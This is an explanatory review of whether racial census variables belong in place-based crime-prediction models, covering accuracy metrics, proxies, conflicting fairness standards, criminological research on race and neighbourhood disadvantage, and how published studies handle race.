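# Racial census data in crime-prediction models: comparability with earlier research, accuracy and fairness

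## How racial census data enter crime prediction

Place-based crime prediction forecasts where and when crime will occur, usually from past police records combined with other information about a city. Many of the models take census data as input, and the US census counts residents by race. A model that forecasts assaults or burglaries for a neighbourhood may therefore include the percentage of residents who are Black or Hispanic, along with figures on income and housing. Researchers include these percentages for several reasons, one of which is that earlier researchers did. Whether the percentages make forecasts more accurate and whether removing them makes forecasts or patrols fairer are separate questions.

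### Forecasting places and scoring people

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson said that the idea of using algorithms to find future crime hot spots arose around 2009. One early tool borrowed from seismology, because a burglary raises the risk of more burglaries nearby, much as an earthquake brings aftershocks. The software marked high-risk squares 500 feet on a side. Another tool added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. A different approach mapped features of the built environment, such as petrol stations that stay open late, and looked for places where several such risks overlapped. Police mostly responded by sending officers to the marked areas to deter offenders.

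The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) separates place-based prediction from person-based prediction, which forecasts, for instance, who will offend or become a victim. Race enters the two differently. COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities consult on bail, sentencing and parole, scores individual defendants and does not take their race as input, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes. In a place-based model, race describes an area's population. It is one of many columns in a public table, and a researcher can include it without assigning a race to anyone.

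### Training and testing

Crime-prediction models often predict crime for census tracts, statistical areas of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 residents. A feature is a number that describes a place, such as its poverty rate or its number of bars. *NORA* (2026), a paper on an automated research agent for spatial data, includes a typical small example in which a model uses nine census features per tract to estimate the 2025 rate of serious crime in each of 169 Atlanta tracts.

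A training algorithm compares the model's estimates with the crime that police recorded in each place and adjusts the model's settings to reduce the errors. Recorded crime leaves out whatever nobody reported and no officer noticed, so a model can fit its training data very well and still be wrong about the crime that was committed. Statisticians call this problem label bias.

A flexible enough model can fit its training data well by memorising them, so researchers hold some data back for testing. In the Atlanta case, the software grouped the tracts into five compact blocks, trained on some blocks and tested on another. It also discarded a strip two tracts wide around the test block, since neighbouring tracts resemble each other and a model could otherwise score well by repeating values from adjacent tracts. This tests whether a model can estimate crime in a neighbourhood that is missing from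 its training data. The alternative is to hold back a later period. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, trained models on Indianapolis crime from 2012 and tested them on each day of 2013. This tests whether forecasts stay accurate over the following year, which is closer to what a police department needs.

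R², one of two scores that recur in this literature, is the share of variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. Suppose four tracts have 10, 20, 30 and 40 crimes, and a model predicts 20, 20, 30 and 30. Guessing the average, 25, for each tract would give squared errors of 225, 25, 25 and 225, which add up to 500. The model's squared errors add up to 200, so its R² is 1 − 200/500, or 0.6. A perfect model scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a model worse than that guess scores below 0.

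AUC suits yes-or-no outcomes. It is the probability that the model ranks a random place with a crime above a random place without one. Suppose two blocks with crimes get risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three blocks without crimes get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs, the model misorders only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking would average 0.5. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) used AUC to evaluate ResourceRouter, a patrol system that the company SoundThinking sells to police. AUC does not take into account who lives in the places where a model is wrong.

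### Race-derived features and proxies

A race-derived census feature is any input computed from counts of residents by race or ethnicity. The simplest are shares, such as percent Black. The Atlanta model uses a majority-race share alongside inputs for poverty, income, education and home ownership. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025) works with areas smaller than census tracts and uses 26 census variables, including race and ethnicity, because earlier studies had found such variables correlated with crime. Mohler and colleagues used the raw counts of white, Black and Hispanic residents in each area.

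Other features are indices computed from shares, such as a racial diversity index, which summarizes the mix of groups in a tract as one number. *Mining large-scale human mobility data for long-term crime prediction* (Kadar and Pletikosa, 2018) uses an index built from five groups. A tract that is 95% Black and a tract that is 95% white both score low on diversity, so a model given only the index, rather than the shares, could not distinguish them by race.

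Racial census data are easiest to overlook when they are part of a composite measure. Criminologists often combine poverty and related conditions into a measure of concentrated disadvantage, and some versions include percent Black, which is not apparent from the name. A developer who deletes the percent-Black column from a dataset but keeps such a composite still has racial data in the model.

A race-blind model, meaning one with no race-derived inputs, can still receive racial information through proxies, which are inputs that are not racial but are correlated with race. When Einarsson and colleagues screened ResourceRouter's inputs at four police agencies, the inputs that most often exceeded their correlation threshold of 0.5 were the poverty rate (correlated with the Black share of residents), the percentage of rented homes (with the white and non-white shares) and median household income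 (with the Hispanic share). They also suspected that liquor stores and pawn shops, which do not come from the census, were proxies. A race-blind model may include all of these inputs.

An input is not objectionable merely because it correlates with race. Poverty, for example, might predict crime for reasons other than that correlation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars still dispute when a correlated trait should count as a proxy for race. Race variables can also be proxies themselves. At the National Academies workshop, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe said they often stand in for a history of discrimination and unequal access to resources. On that view, percent Black improves a forecast because it reflects conditions that the other variables measure badly or miss.

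### What fairness could mean for a place

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2016 dispute over whether COMPAS treated Black defendants unfairly set off much of the current debate about formal standards of fairness. Standards that compare groups of people need some adapting for predictions about places, because they have to use the race of the people who live there. Mohler and colleagues count the members of each group who live in the patrolled squares. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the officers sent to Black and to White neighbourhoods in Baltimore.

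Demographic parity of patrols requires that each group receive the same amount of patrol per resident. To measure this in Indianapolis, Mohler and colleagues counted how many members of each group lived in the 50 highest-risk squares each day, averaged the counts over days and divided by the group's population in the city. Under an ordinary model, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per resident as white residents, and Hispanic residents received two to four times as much. Critics of patrol software usually have this standard in mind. Einarsson and colleagues knew of no paper in which critics accused such systems of unequal error rates.

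It is still natural to ask for equal error rates, meaning that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same across groups. The false positive rate is the share of crime-free places that the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of places with crime that it misses.

Calibration means that predicted risks match how often crimes occur. If a model assigns a 20% risk to some set of blocks, a fifth of them should have a crime, and this should hold within each group or neighbourhood. *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023) points out that a model can be calibrated over a whole city but miscalibrated in particular neighbourhoods, because overestimates in one cancel underestimates in another.

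These standards can conflict, even though each sounds reasonable alone. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have the same population and 100 blocks each. Nearly everyone in Eastside is Black, and nearly everyone in Westside is white. In one month, 45 Eastside blocks and 17 Westside blocks have a recorded burglary. The model gives every block a risk of either 80% or 10%. In Eastside, 50 blocks are rated 80%, and 40 of those have a burglary, as do five of the other 50. In Westside, ten blocks are rated 80%, and eight of those have a burglary, as do nine of the other 90. The model is perfectly calibrated in both neighbourhoods, because burglaries occur on 80% of the blocks rated 80% and 10% of the blocks rated 10%.

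Police have 60 patrols. They can send one to each block with an 80% risk, or give each neighbourhood 30 and send those to its highest-risk blocks. The table gives the expected results, assuming that patrols do not change where burglaries happen.

| | Eastside, by risk | Westside, by risk | Eastside, equal split | Westside, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 50 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Patrolled blocks that have a burglary | 80% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
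| Crime-free blocks that get a patrol | 18% | 2% | 11% | 24% |
| Burgled blocks that get no patrol | 11% | 53% | 47% | 41% |

Patrolling by risk gives Eastside five times the patrols of Westside, though it has only about 2.6 times the burgled blocks. Quiet blocks are far more likely to be patrolled in Eastside than in Westside, while burgled blocks are far more likely to go without a patrol in Westside. Splitting the patrols equally achieves demographic parity but reverses the false-positive gap. It also covers 34 burgled blocks instead of 48, and the whole loss falls on Eastside, where the number of burgled blocks without a patrol rises from five to 21. Splitting the patrols about 39 to 21 would equalize the false positive rates at roughly 14%, but would not achieve demographic parity or equal miss rates.

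Mohler and colleagues warn of this loss, because parity diverts police from minority victims where minority residents suffer more crime. They add that if biased arrests inflated the recorded figures, some of the lost accuracy was never real. Neither the example nor a model based only on recorded crime can show which case applies.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups have even slightly different underlying rates of the outcome, an imperfect tool whose flags are equally reliable for both must have unequal error rates. In an example from a University of Toronto lecture, flags are right 80% of the time in both groups, but the false positive rates are 25% and 18%.

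Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put a size on the conflict. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated overall, they prove that

miscalibration between groups + error imbalance between groups = mean squared error × (group's share of positive cases − group's share of negative cases),

with each term on the left weighted by how common the cases are and how far the groups overlap. In the example the model's mean squared error is 0.111. Eastside has 73% of the burgled blocks and 40% of the crime-free ones, a difference of 0.33. The total to distribute is therefore about 0.036, and since the scores are perfectly calibrated, all of it lands on error imbalance. Adjusting a model can move unfairness from one term to another. If the adjustment also costs accuracy, the total grows. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to make a model fair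 by deleting an input that helps it predict.

Calibration and balance across groups do not always conflict when a model predicts counts or rates, as many crime models do, rather than a yes or no. For such outcomes, Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect model that is both calibrated and balanced, even though the groups differ. The two do conflict when a group's share of cases rises (or falls) steadily with the outcome and the predictions do not exaggerate differences in the outcome. Both conditions seem plausible for crime by tract, but someone would have to check them in each city.

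### Research models and police models

Researchers who include racial census data can compare their crime-prediction models with earlier ones that used the same data. If a researcher testing whether taxi data improve crime forecasts drops percent Black from the baseline others have used, and her R² is lower than a published one, she cannot tell whether the taxi data were less useful or the missing variable lowered the score. Kadar and Pletikosa kept race for this reason, which is a fair one, but they suggested checking the models without it, especially before operational use.

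A police department uses forecasts to decide which streets to patrol and has no published baseline to match. If a forecast is wrong, officers may patrol a quiet block or miss one where burglaries occur. Ferguson reported a concern that labelling an area high-crime would justify more police stops there. Semsar and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, argue that a police presence that reassures people in a white neighbourhood can frighten people in a Black one. They also say that Baltimore's police adopted predictive tools without first studying how the tools would work in that city.

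Whether to include race may therefore depend on the use, since accuracy matters in both uses but comparability with earlier studies matters only in research. Ratcliffe told the workshop about an algorithm that predicted victimisation more accurately with race included. Its designers left race off by default, and Ratcliffe was not aware of any user who had turned it on.

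## What criminology found about racial composition and crime

Racial composition became a standard variable in crime research through a theory that attributed crime to neighbourhoods rather than to the groups living in them. In the early twentieth century, Clifford Shaw and Henry McKay studied several decades of juvenile court records in Chicago. As Pratt (2001) recounts in *Assessing the Relative Effects of Macro-Level Predictors of Crime*, they found that delinquency stayed concentrated in the same slum districts no matter which ethnic group lived there, and that a group's delinquency rate fell once its members moved to better areas.

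Shaw and McKay's explanation became known as social disorganization theory. They thought that poverty, rapid turnover of residents and a mix of racial and ethnic groups weakened schools, churches and voluntary organizations. Adults then had less control over the neighbourhood's teenagers, who learned from older delinquents. In this account, racial mix affects crime only indirectly, by making neighbours less likely to deal with each other and so less able to act together.

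The census has no question about whether neighbours trust one another, so later researchers mostly measured the conditions that were supposed to weaken trust. They measured economic status by household income and turnover by the share of residents who had recently moved. When Robert Sampson and others added family disruption to the theory, researchers measured it by the share of divorced adults or of households headed by women. Some measured racial mix with a diversity index, but many used percent non-white or percent Black and still called it "racial heterogeneity".

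That label is odd because a tract where every resident is Black has no racial mix, yet it gets the highest possible score on percent Black. A variable meant to capture mixture had come to measure one group's share of the population, and researchers increasingly interpreted it as a sign of disadvantage instead.

### How strong the correlation is

*Assessing Macro-Level Predictors and Theories of Crime* (Pratt and Cullen, 2005), a meta-analysis of more than 200 of these studies, concluded that racial heterogeneity, poverty and family disruption were among the strongest and most stable predictors of crime. Most measures of policing and tough sentencing were among the weakest.

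The project began as Pratt's dissertation, which covers 1,984 estimates from 214 studies published between 1960 and 1999. Pratt used standardized regression coefficients, which put variables with different units on one scale. A coefficient of 0.3 means that a place one standard deviation higher on one variable, and equal on the others in the model, has a crime rate 0.3 standard deviations higher on average.

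Of 31 predictors, percent non-white ranked fourth, with an average coefficient above 0.3. Percent Black ranked seventh, family disruption ninth and poverty tenth, all with average coefficients above 0.2. A true diversity index ranked fifteenth. Several of the top predictors were based on only a few studies, so the ranks of the racial measures, poverty and family disruption are more reliable than those of some predictors above them.

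These averages vary considerably across studies. Percent non-white ranked only fifteenth for property crime. Among studies of blocks and census tracts, the scale at which most forecasting models work, poverty (0.35) ranked slightly above percent non-white (0.32), while among studies of whole cities percent non-white ranked first. Coefficients for the racial measures were larger by about 0.26 in studies confined to the United States, and smaller by about 0.11 where researchers controlled for variables from rival theories. Both differences suggest that the racial measures partly reflect American social conditions that other variables can also capture. Pratt cautions that such a meta-analysis measures how closely two things vary together and cannot show whether one causes the other.

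### What neighbours do in Chicago

In a 1997 study of Chicago, researchers tried to observe the step that census data leave out. They merged 847 census tracts into 343 neighbourhoods of about 8,000 people each, and in 1995 interviewed 8,782 residents. They asked five questions about whether neighbours would step in if, for example, children were skipping school or spraying graffiti, and five about whether people nearby trusted and helped each other. The two sets of answers were so closely correlated across neighbourhoods (0.8) that the researchers combined them into one measure, called collective efficacy.

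They also used factor analysis, a method that groups variables that rise and fall together, to reduce ten census variables to three groups. The first group became their index of concentrated disadvantage and included poverty, public assistance, unemployment, households headed by women, residents under 18 and percent Black. Percent Black had the weakest link to the index, with a loading of 0.60 against at least 0.86 for the others.

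The disadvantage index predicted all three measures of violence in the study: residents' reports of nearby violence, their own victimization and homicides in police records. Adding collective efficacy to the model cut the coefficient on disadvantage by about a third for homicide, by nearly two fifths for reports of nearby violence and by two thirds for victimization. So poor neighbourhoods had more violence partly because neighbours there were less able or willing to act together. Two of the three measures came from interviews, so biased police records cannot fully explain the link between disadvantage and violence.

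To separate disadvantage from percent Black, the researchers repeated the analysis in the 125 neighbourhoods that were at least three-quarters Black, where racial composition hardly varied. Poorer neighbourhoods still had less collective efficacy, and those with less collective efficacy still had more violence. This is good evidence that the pattern can arise without differences in racial composition. It is weaker evidence that low collective efficacy causes violence, because fear of violence may also make residents less willing to confront troublemakers. Collective efficacy was still associated with violence after the researchers controlled for earlier homicides, but most of their data came from a single point in time.

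Sampson co-wrote both the study and the main theory of race and neighbourhood crime, so an outside check was welcome. Maxwell, Garner and Skogan (2018) reanalysed the archived data in *Collective Efficacy and Violence in Chicago Neighborhoods* and reproduced nearly all of the core results. Their reanalysis confirms the calculations but does not show that the same results would hold in another city.

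### Race as a marker of exposure

In 1995, Sampson and William Julius Wilson argued that neighbourhood violence has the same basic causes among Black and white Americans, but that the two groups are exposed to those causes to different degrees. Segregation, the loss of industrial jobs and decisions about where to build public housing had concentrated poverty in Black neighbourhoods. In their view, race was a marker for this disadvantage and did not itself cause violence. Criminologists came to call this argument the racial invariance thesis.

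*Cultural Mechanisms and Killing Fields* (Sampson and Bean, 2006) reports that almost half of poor Black Americans typically lived in areas of extreme poverty, compared with under a tenth of poor white Americans. A later study of Chicago, in which Sampson took part, found that Black residents who were not poor lived in poorer neighbourhoods, on average, than poor white residents.

In *Reassessing "Toward a Theory of Race, Crime, and Urban Inequality"*, Sampson, Wilson and Katz (2018) reviewed the evidence two decades after the original essay and found broad but qualified support for its theory. Disadvantage predicted violence in many cities, for several kinds of crime and in both Black and white neighbourhoods. In Baton Rouge, the relationship between percent Black and violent crime disappeared once researchers accounted for disadvantage and social disorganization.

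In many other studies, the link between race and crime shrank after controls for social and economic conditions but did not disappear. One national analysis found that Black Americans' risk of serious violent victimization was 71% higher than white Americans'. Controls for poverty, urban residence, age and employment reduced the gap to 22%. In another study, structural conditions explained only about half of the racial gap in homicide. A third compared neighbourhoods across the country and found that, after controls for disadvantage, violence was still more common in non-white neighbourhoods than in white ones, except for Latino neighbourhoods. Some researchers have found that disadvantage raises crime less in Black areas than in white ones, which contradicts a strict reading of racial invariance.

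The criminologist James Unnever takes the unexplained remainder as evidence against the thesis. He objects that a theory of general causes leaves no room for experiences particular to African Americans, such as slavery and Jim Crow laws, not that it ignores some innate racial difference. Sampson and colleagues reply that these experiences helped to create the disadvantage their theory is about. They add that no study measures disadvantage completely, least of all disadvantage handed down over generations, so some gap will remain even if the thesis is true. As for the unequal coefficients, they say they claimed only that the same conditions raise crime in both groups, not that they raise it by the same amount.

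The reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to refute, because unmeasured disadvantage could account for any remaining gap, however large. Sampson and colleagues would accept as counter-evidence a condition that consistently raised crime in white neighbourhoods and lowered it in Black ones, but they know of none. A study of tracts in 25 cities found that each further step in disadvantage adds less crime than the last, and Black neighbourhoods are mostly at the high end of the scale. This may explain why disadvantage has a weaker effect in Black areas.

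Because the remainder exists, percent Black may improve a forecast no matter who is right about it.

### Why regressions struggle to separate race from disadvantage

A regression can isolate the role of racial composition only by comparing neighbourhoods that are equally disadvantaged but racially different. Chicago had few such neighbourhoods. The table groups the least racially mixed neighbourhoods in the 1997 study by economic status, using bands that divide all 343 neighbourhoods into thirds.

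| Neighbourhoods at least 75% | Low status | Middle status | High status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 77 | 37 | 11 |
| White | 0 | 5 | 69 |
| Latino | 12 | 9 | 0 |

None of the low-status neighbourhoods in Chicago was predominantly white. A regression can still estimate how much crime a very poor white neighbourhood there would have, but only by extrapolating from better-off white neighbourhoods. More data from Chicago would not help, because the city has no such neighbourhoods. Shaw and McKay had recognised this problem by the 1940s. Sampson and Bean repeat their warning and add that the usual regressions in criminology rely on a comparison that does not exist.

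Some researchers got around this by studying Columbus, Ohio, which has very disadvantaged Black and white neighbourhoods. Their results were consistent with the invariance thesis. Another approach is to study people instead of places. Sampson and two colleagues followed almost 3,000 young Chicagoans sampled from a wide range of neighbourhoods, and could explain more than 60% of the difference in violence between Black and white youths. Neighbourhood conditions accounted for the largest part. Differences in IQ scores and impulsivity accounted for only 6%, and family poverty for none.

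Even where comparable neighbourhoods exist, a high correlation between two predictors makes their separate coefficients unstable. Suppose, in an invented city, that percent Black and disadvantage have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Crime has a correlation of 0.62 with percent Black and 0.65 with disadvantage. With two standardized predictors, the coefficient on the first is

When a regression predicts crime from two variables, each variable's standardized coefficient equals (its correlation with crime − the other's correlation with crime × the correlation between the two) ÷ (1 − the square of the correlation between the two).

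For percent Black this gives (0.62 − 0.65 × 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.81), or 0.18. For disadvantage it gives 0.48. A criminologist would probably conclude that disadvantage matters much more. If a slightly different set of tracts reversed the first two correlations, so that the correlation was 0.65 for percent Black and 0.62 for disadvantage, the coefficients would swap too. The two models fit equally well, with an R² of 0.43 in both cases, but they support opposite accounts of what drives crime.

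Published coefficients have shifted in this way. Hipp's *Income Inequality, Race, and Place* (2006) analysed more than 3,000 census tracts in 19 cities. Poverty predicted robbery and murder until Hipp added income inequality to the model, after which the poverty coefficients were no longer statistically significant. Hipp also could not include inequality within racial groups alongside overall inequality, because the two had a correlation of 0.91. The other variables, including percent Black and poverty, did not cause similar problems in a sample of that size. Large samples from many cities can therefore reduce the instability, but they cannot provide data on poor white neighbourhoods in cities that have none.

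Poor measurement of deprivation adds to the problem. If percent Black is correlated with deprivation that the poverty rate doesn't capture, its coefficient can be large even if racial composition has no effect of its own on crime.

### Percent Black is not diversity

Studies that measure racial diversity separately report different results. Hipp used an index equal to one minus the sum of the squared population shares of five groups. It is 0 for a tract where everyone belongs to one group, 0.5 for a tract split evenly between two groups and about 0.67 for an even split among three.

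When Hipp put this index and percent Black into the same models, tracts with a higher share of Black residents had more violent crime. A rise of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with 12% to 15% more assault, robbery, burglary and car theft, but not with more murder. Among hypothetical tracts, the models predicted more robbery in the most racially mixed than in any other, including an all-Black tract. Hipp's explanation is that neighbours of different groups have less contact, which matters for crimes between strangers but less for murder, since killers often know their victims.

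More recent work does not support this. Kim and Wo (2025), in *Linking Neighborhood Crime to Racial Diversity, Immigrant Concentration, and Ethnic Heterogeneity among Immigrants*, found that racial diversity was unrelated to most types of crime, and that where the two were related, more diverse neighbourhoods had less crime. Neighbourhoods with more immigrants had less property crime, and those whose immigrants came from a wider mix of ethnic groups had less crime of every type, the reverse of what Shaw and McKay would have expected.

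Researchers have yet to agree on how these conditions combine. Gostjev (2016), in *United We Stand?*, found that immigration did more to protect a neighbourhood against violent crime where ethnic diversity was greater. Kim and Wo found that the protective effect was clearer where the immigrants were ethnically alike. The two results may be compatible, since diversity among all residents is not the same as diversity among immigrants. Still, a modeller cannot assume that a diversity index will raise or lower predicted crime. Older findings about "racial heterogeneity" do not settle the question, because they were mostly about percent non-white and percent Black.

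### From explanation to prediction

Criminologists often include percent Black in a regression to avoid bias in the other coefficients. Pratt advises researchers to consider controlling for it, along with poverty and family disruption, because if they leave out a strong predictor, they may attribute its influence to something else. This is sound advice for estimating whether, say, unemployment raises crime. Researchers later used the same variables in prediction studies, but a forecaster needs to know whether a variable reduces errors in places or periods outside the training data.

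A variable's coefficient is a poor guide to how much the variable improves prediction. In the first version of the invented city, percent Black has a coefficient of 0.18, which many criminologists would consider worth reporting, but adding it to a model that contains only disadvantage raises R² from 0.423 to just 0.429. Even that small gain might vanish on new tracts, because it was measured on the same tracts used to estimate the coefficients.

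Forecasting models also usually include past crime, which many explanatory regressions leave out. In the 1997 Chicago study, the coefficient of disadvantage on homicide was 0.73 with only the other census factors in the model and 0.49 once collective efficacy was added. It fell to 0.18 when the model also included the homicide rate from five to seven years earlier. Past homicides already contained much of the information that the census data provided about later ones. Racial composition may add even less to a police model that uses last month's burglaries, although a model for neighbourhoods with no crime records would have to rely more on the census.

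Sampson and colleagues describe research by María Vélez and others in which the link between a neighbourhood's Black share and its violence varied from city to city, and was often not significant in cities with favourable politics. A model trained in cities where the link is strong would overestimate violence in the Black neighbourhoods of cities where it is weak.

Criminological research supports a hypothesis that forecasters can test. If race is a marker of exposure to bad conditions, as Sampson and Wilson argued, a model with good measures of those conditions should lose little accuracy when percent Black is removed. A model with crude measures may lose more, and the loss would show how much the other variables failed to capture rather than anything about the residents themselves.

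## How published prediction studies use race

New York is a good place to test whether a crime model needs percent Black when it already has other measures of a neighbourhood. In a 2018 study of the city, Kadar and Pletikosa gave their models 89 features of each census tract, only three of them derived from race data. They didn't retrain the models without those three, but their results limit how much the three could have added. They also explained why they kept the race features, which few researchers do.

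### Predicting crime in New York's census tracts

The census records where people live but not where they spend the day. Kadar and Pletikosa, then at ETH Zurich, wanted to know whether data on people's movements would make up for this. They used police records of five felonies from 2014 and 2015: grand larceny (theft above a certain value), robbery, burglary, assault and vehicle theft. They studied 2,154 of the city's 2,167 tracts, leaving out those that were all water or shoreline, or that consisted of a military post or a jail. They kept parks and airports, where almost nobody lives but crimes still happen.

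The models predicted the logarithm of each tract's yearly crime count. On this scale, predicting 20 crimes where there were 10 is as large an error as predicting 200 where there were 100, so a few high-crime tracts do not dominate the score.

Twelve of the features came from the census. They were the tract's area and population, the shares of residents who were male, Black, Hispanic or poor, the shares of homes that were vacant or rented, the share of residents who had moved in before 2010, and diversity indices for race, age and income. Most of the other features described human activity. Kadar and Pletikosa collected data on more than 273,000 venues from Foursquare, an app whose users check in at shops, bars and other places, and added subway turnstile counts and records of about 340 million taxi rides.

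Kadar and Pletikosa trained three algorithms that combine hundreds of decision trees. A decision tree sorts tracts into groups by a series of questions, such as whether more than a fifth of residents are poor, and predicts an average for each group. In the main test, they trained the algorithms on 80% of the tracts and predicted crime in the other 20%. They did this five times, with a different 20% each time. The table gives the highest R² among the three algorithms for 2015.

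| Crime | Census only | Census and venue counts | Mobility only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Grand larceny | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Robbery | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Assault | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Burglary | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Vehicle theft | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Models using only mobility data predicted total crime better than models using only census data. The margin was wide for grand larceny, which includes pickpocketing and so depends on where crowds gather. Kadar and Pletikosa called this result an important step towards fairer crime prediction.

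The results do not fully support that conclusion. The mobility-only model leaves out census data on poverty, vacancy and renting as well as race, so its scores do not isolate the contribution of race. It predicts theft better than the census model but assault much worse, with an R² of 0.27 for assault against the census model's 0.48. Kadar and Pletikosa also did not measure fairness, for instance by comparing errors in Black and white neighbourhoods. They acknowledge that Foursquare's users are younger, richer and better educated than average, so a model that relies on check-ins may underestimate how busy poorer areas are.

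### How much the racial features could have added

The table gives a rough upper limit on how much removing only the three race-derived features from the full model would lower R². The remaining model would still have all the mobility data and nine census features, so it should predict at least as well as the mobility-only model, unless the extra features made it worse. The loss in R² should therefore be no larger than the gap between the last two columns. That gap is 0.07 for grand larceny, which is a useful limit, but 0.31 for assault, which is too large to be informative.

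Kadar and Pletikosa also trained on 2014 and predicted 2015 in the same tracts, a task closer to what police do. The best model with all features had an R² of 0.89 for total crime and 0.77 for assault, compared with 0.87 and 0.72 with mobility features alone. By the same reasoning, removing the racial features should have lowered R² by at most 0.02 for total crime and 0.05 for assault or any other individual crime. These limits are much tighter than the previous ones.

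The likely explanation is that a tract's crime count changes little from one year to the next. Decision trees can use almost any detailed set of features to tell tracts apart and then repeat each tract's crime level from the year before. The limits therefore also apply only to accuracy. A model that can distinguish individual tracts using taxi rides and check-ins can give a Black neighbourhood the same prediction as before without any data on race.

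Kadar and Pletikosa also ranked the features by importance. The census features ranked high, especially those they associated with concentrated disadvantage. Their indicators of disadvantage and of the population at risk included poverty, percent Black and percent Hispanic. The model predicted more crime in tracts with a larger share of minority residents, with the steepest increase for assault, and perhaps slightly less crime in highly diverse tracts.

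Like a regression coefficient, an importance ranking doesn't reliably show how much accuracy a model would lose without a feature. Measuring that loss requires retraining the model without the feature. Kadar and Pletikosa's *Supplementary material* defines a feature's importance as the amount by which splitting tracts on that feature makes the tracts within each resulting group more alike in crime, averaged over all the trees. If percent Black and poverty carry much the same information, some trees will split on one and some on the other, and both may rank high. If either is removed, the trees can split on the other instead, and the model loses little accuracy.

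### The reasons for keeping race

Kadar and Pletikosa kept race as a variable so they could benchmark against a 2016 study of Chicago. They also wanted to be consistent with criminology, for which they cited Pratt and Cullen's meta-analysis.

Kadar and Pletikosa suggested reporting results without race, but neither their published article nor its supplement contains them. The supplement adds three sets of features to the four in the article. These combine census data with Foursquare, subway or taxi data, and all three keep the racial features. Since Kadar and Pletikosa had already trained their models on seven sets, an eighth without race would have been little extra work.

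The Chicago study, Wang, Kifer and colleagues' *Crime rate inference with big data* (2016), started from the idea that people are influenced by the places they travel to as well as the places next door. A taxi ride therefore connects two distant neighbourhoods much as a hyperlink connects two web pages. According to Penn State's announcement, *Data on taxi routes and points of interest may improve crime predictions*, the team combined taxi trips from the last three months of 2013 with 112,000 Foursquare places. Their demographic data covered population, poverty, a disadvantage index and ethnic diversity. Other researchers who cite the study say it also used percent Black. *Inequality, Crime and Public Health* (2022), a survey of urban data science, reports that the new data cut the prediction error by 17.6 percentage points.

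Kadar and Pletikosa built a New York version of the Chicago team's neighbourhood features from their own census data and venue counts, rather than comparing their scores with that figure. The scores for this version are in the second column of the table, and their full model beat it by 0.04 for total crime. Because they trained both models themselves on the same tracts, they could have removed race from both and still learned whether mobility data helped, although the weaker model would then no longer have matched the Chicago model's features.

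### Race in other prediction studies

Many studies include race because earlier work did. *Analyzing the Impact of Foursquare and Streetlight Data with Human Demographics* (2020), on crime in Halifax, Canada, included data on Aboriginal people and visible minorities among its demographic features, and introduced these features as ones that researchers had widely used. Ristea, Al Boni and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial crime distribution and prediction for sporting events using social media*, forecast crime in Chicago on the days of basketball and hockey games. Their candidate inputs included the white, Black, Asian and Hispanic populations. They predicted crime for squares 200 metres on a side but had census data only for whole tracts. They divided the tract figures among the squares, so the racial figures for each square were less precise than they appeared.

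In *Socio-economic, built environment, and mobility conditions associated with crime*, De Nadai, Xu and colleagues (2020) modelled serious crime in Boston, Los Angeles, Chicago and Bogotá without the usual racial variables, such as percent Black. They cited the Chicago taxi study as an example of work that used them. They left these variables out to avoid bias against particular groups, and because a category that matters in one country may hardly exist in another. They measured disadvantage using only unemployment, poverty and residential turnover.

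They described the resulting model as "race-neutral", but they kept an index of ethnic diversity computed from the population shares of six groups, so the model still has one race-derived feature and is not race-blind. In all the cities, areas with more diverse surroundings had more crime, but in New York, tracts that were themselves diverse looked slightly safer, if anything.

The four-city models nonetheless explained a good deal of the variation in crime without percent Black. In Chicago, a model that used only the resident population and the numbers of shops, food outlets and nightlife spots accounted for 9% of the variation, while a model with disadvantage, turnover and ethnic diversity accounted for 66%. De Nadai and colleagues never included percent Black, so how much it would have added is unknown. They published their code and data, so another researcher could test this. Kadar and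 Pletikosa never ran their models without percent Black, so its contribution there is also unknown.

Some models do not use census data. *AIST* (2020) is a neural network that predicts crime in Chicago's communities from past crime, conditions in neighbouring areas, taxi flows and the kinds of places in each area. Kadar and Pletikosa describe a family of short-term models that use only past crime records. These models avoid racial inputs but work only where such records exist.

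The practice has not died out. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025) and the Atlanta model in *NORA* (2026) both include racial census data.

### Racial variables in standard datasets

Researchers can also use racial variables because a ready-made dataset includes them. One widely available dataset, *Communities and Crime* (Redmond, 2009), covers 1,994 US communities and combines data from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and FBI crime figures for 1995. Researchers usually use it to predict each community's rate of violent crime (murder, rape, robbery and assault) from 122 other variables.

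Redmond included any variable with a plausible connection to crime, because the dataset was meant for testing algorithms that select or weight inputs. Ten of the census columns are explicitly racial. Four give the percentages of residents who are Black, white, Asian and Hispanic, and six give income per person for different racial and ethnic groups. Other columns, such as the share of residents born abroad or speaking only English, could act as proxies for race.

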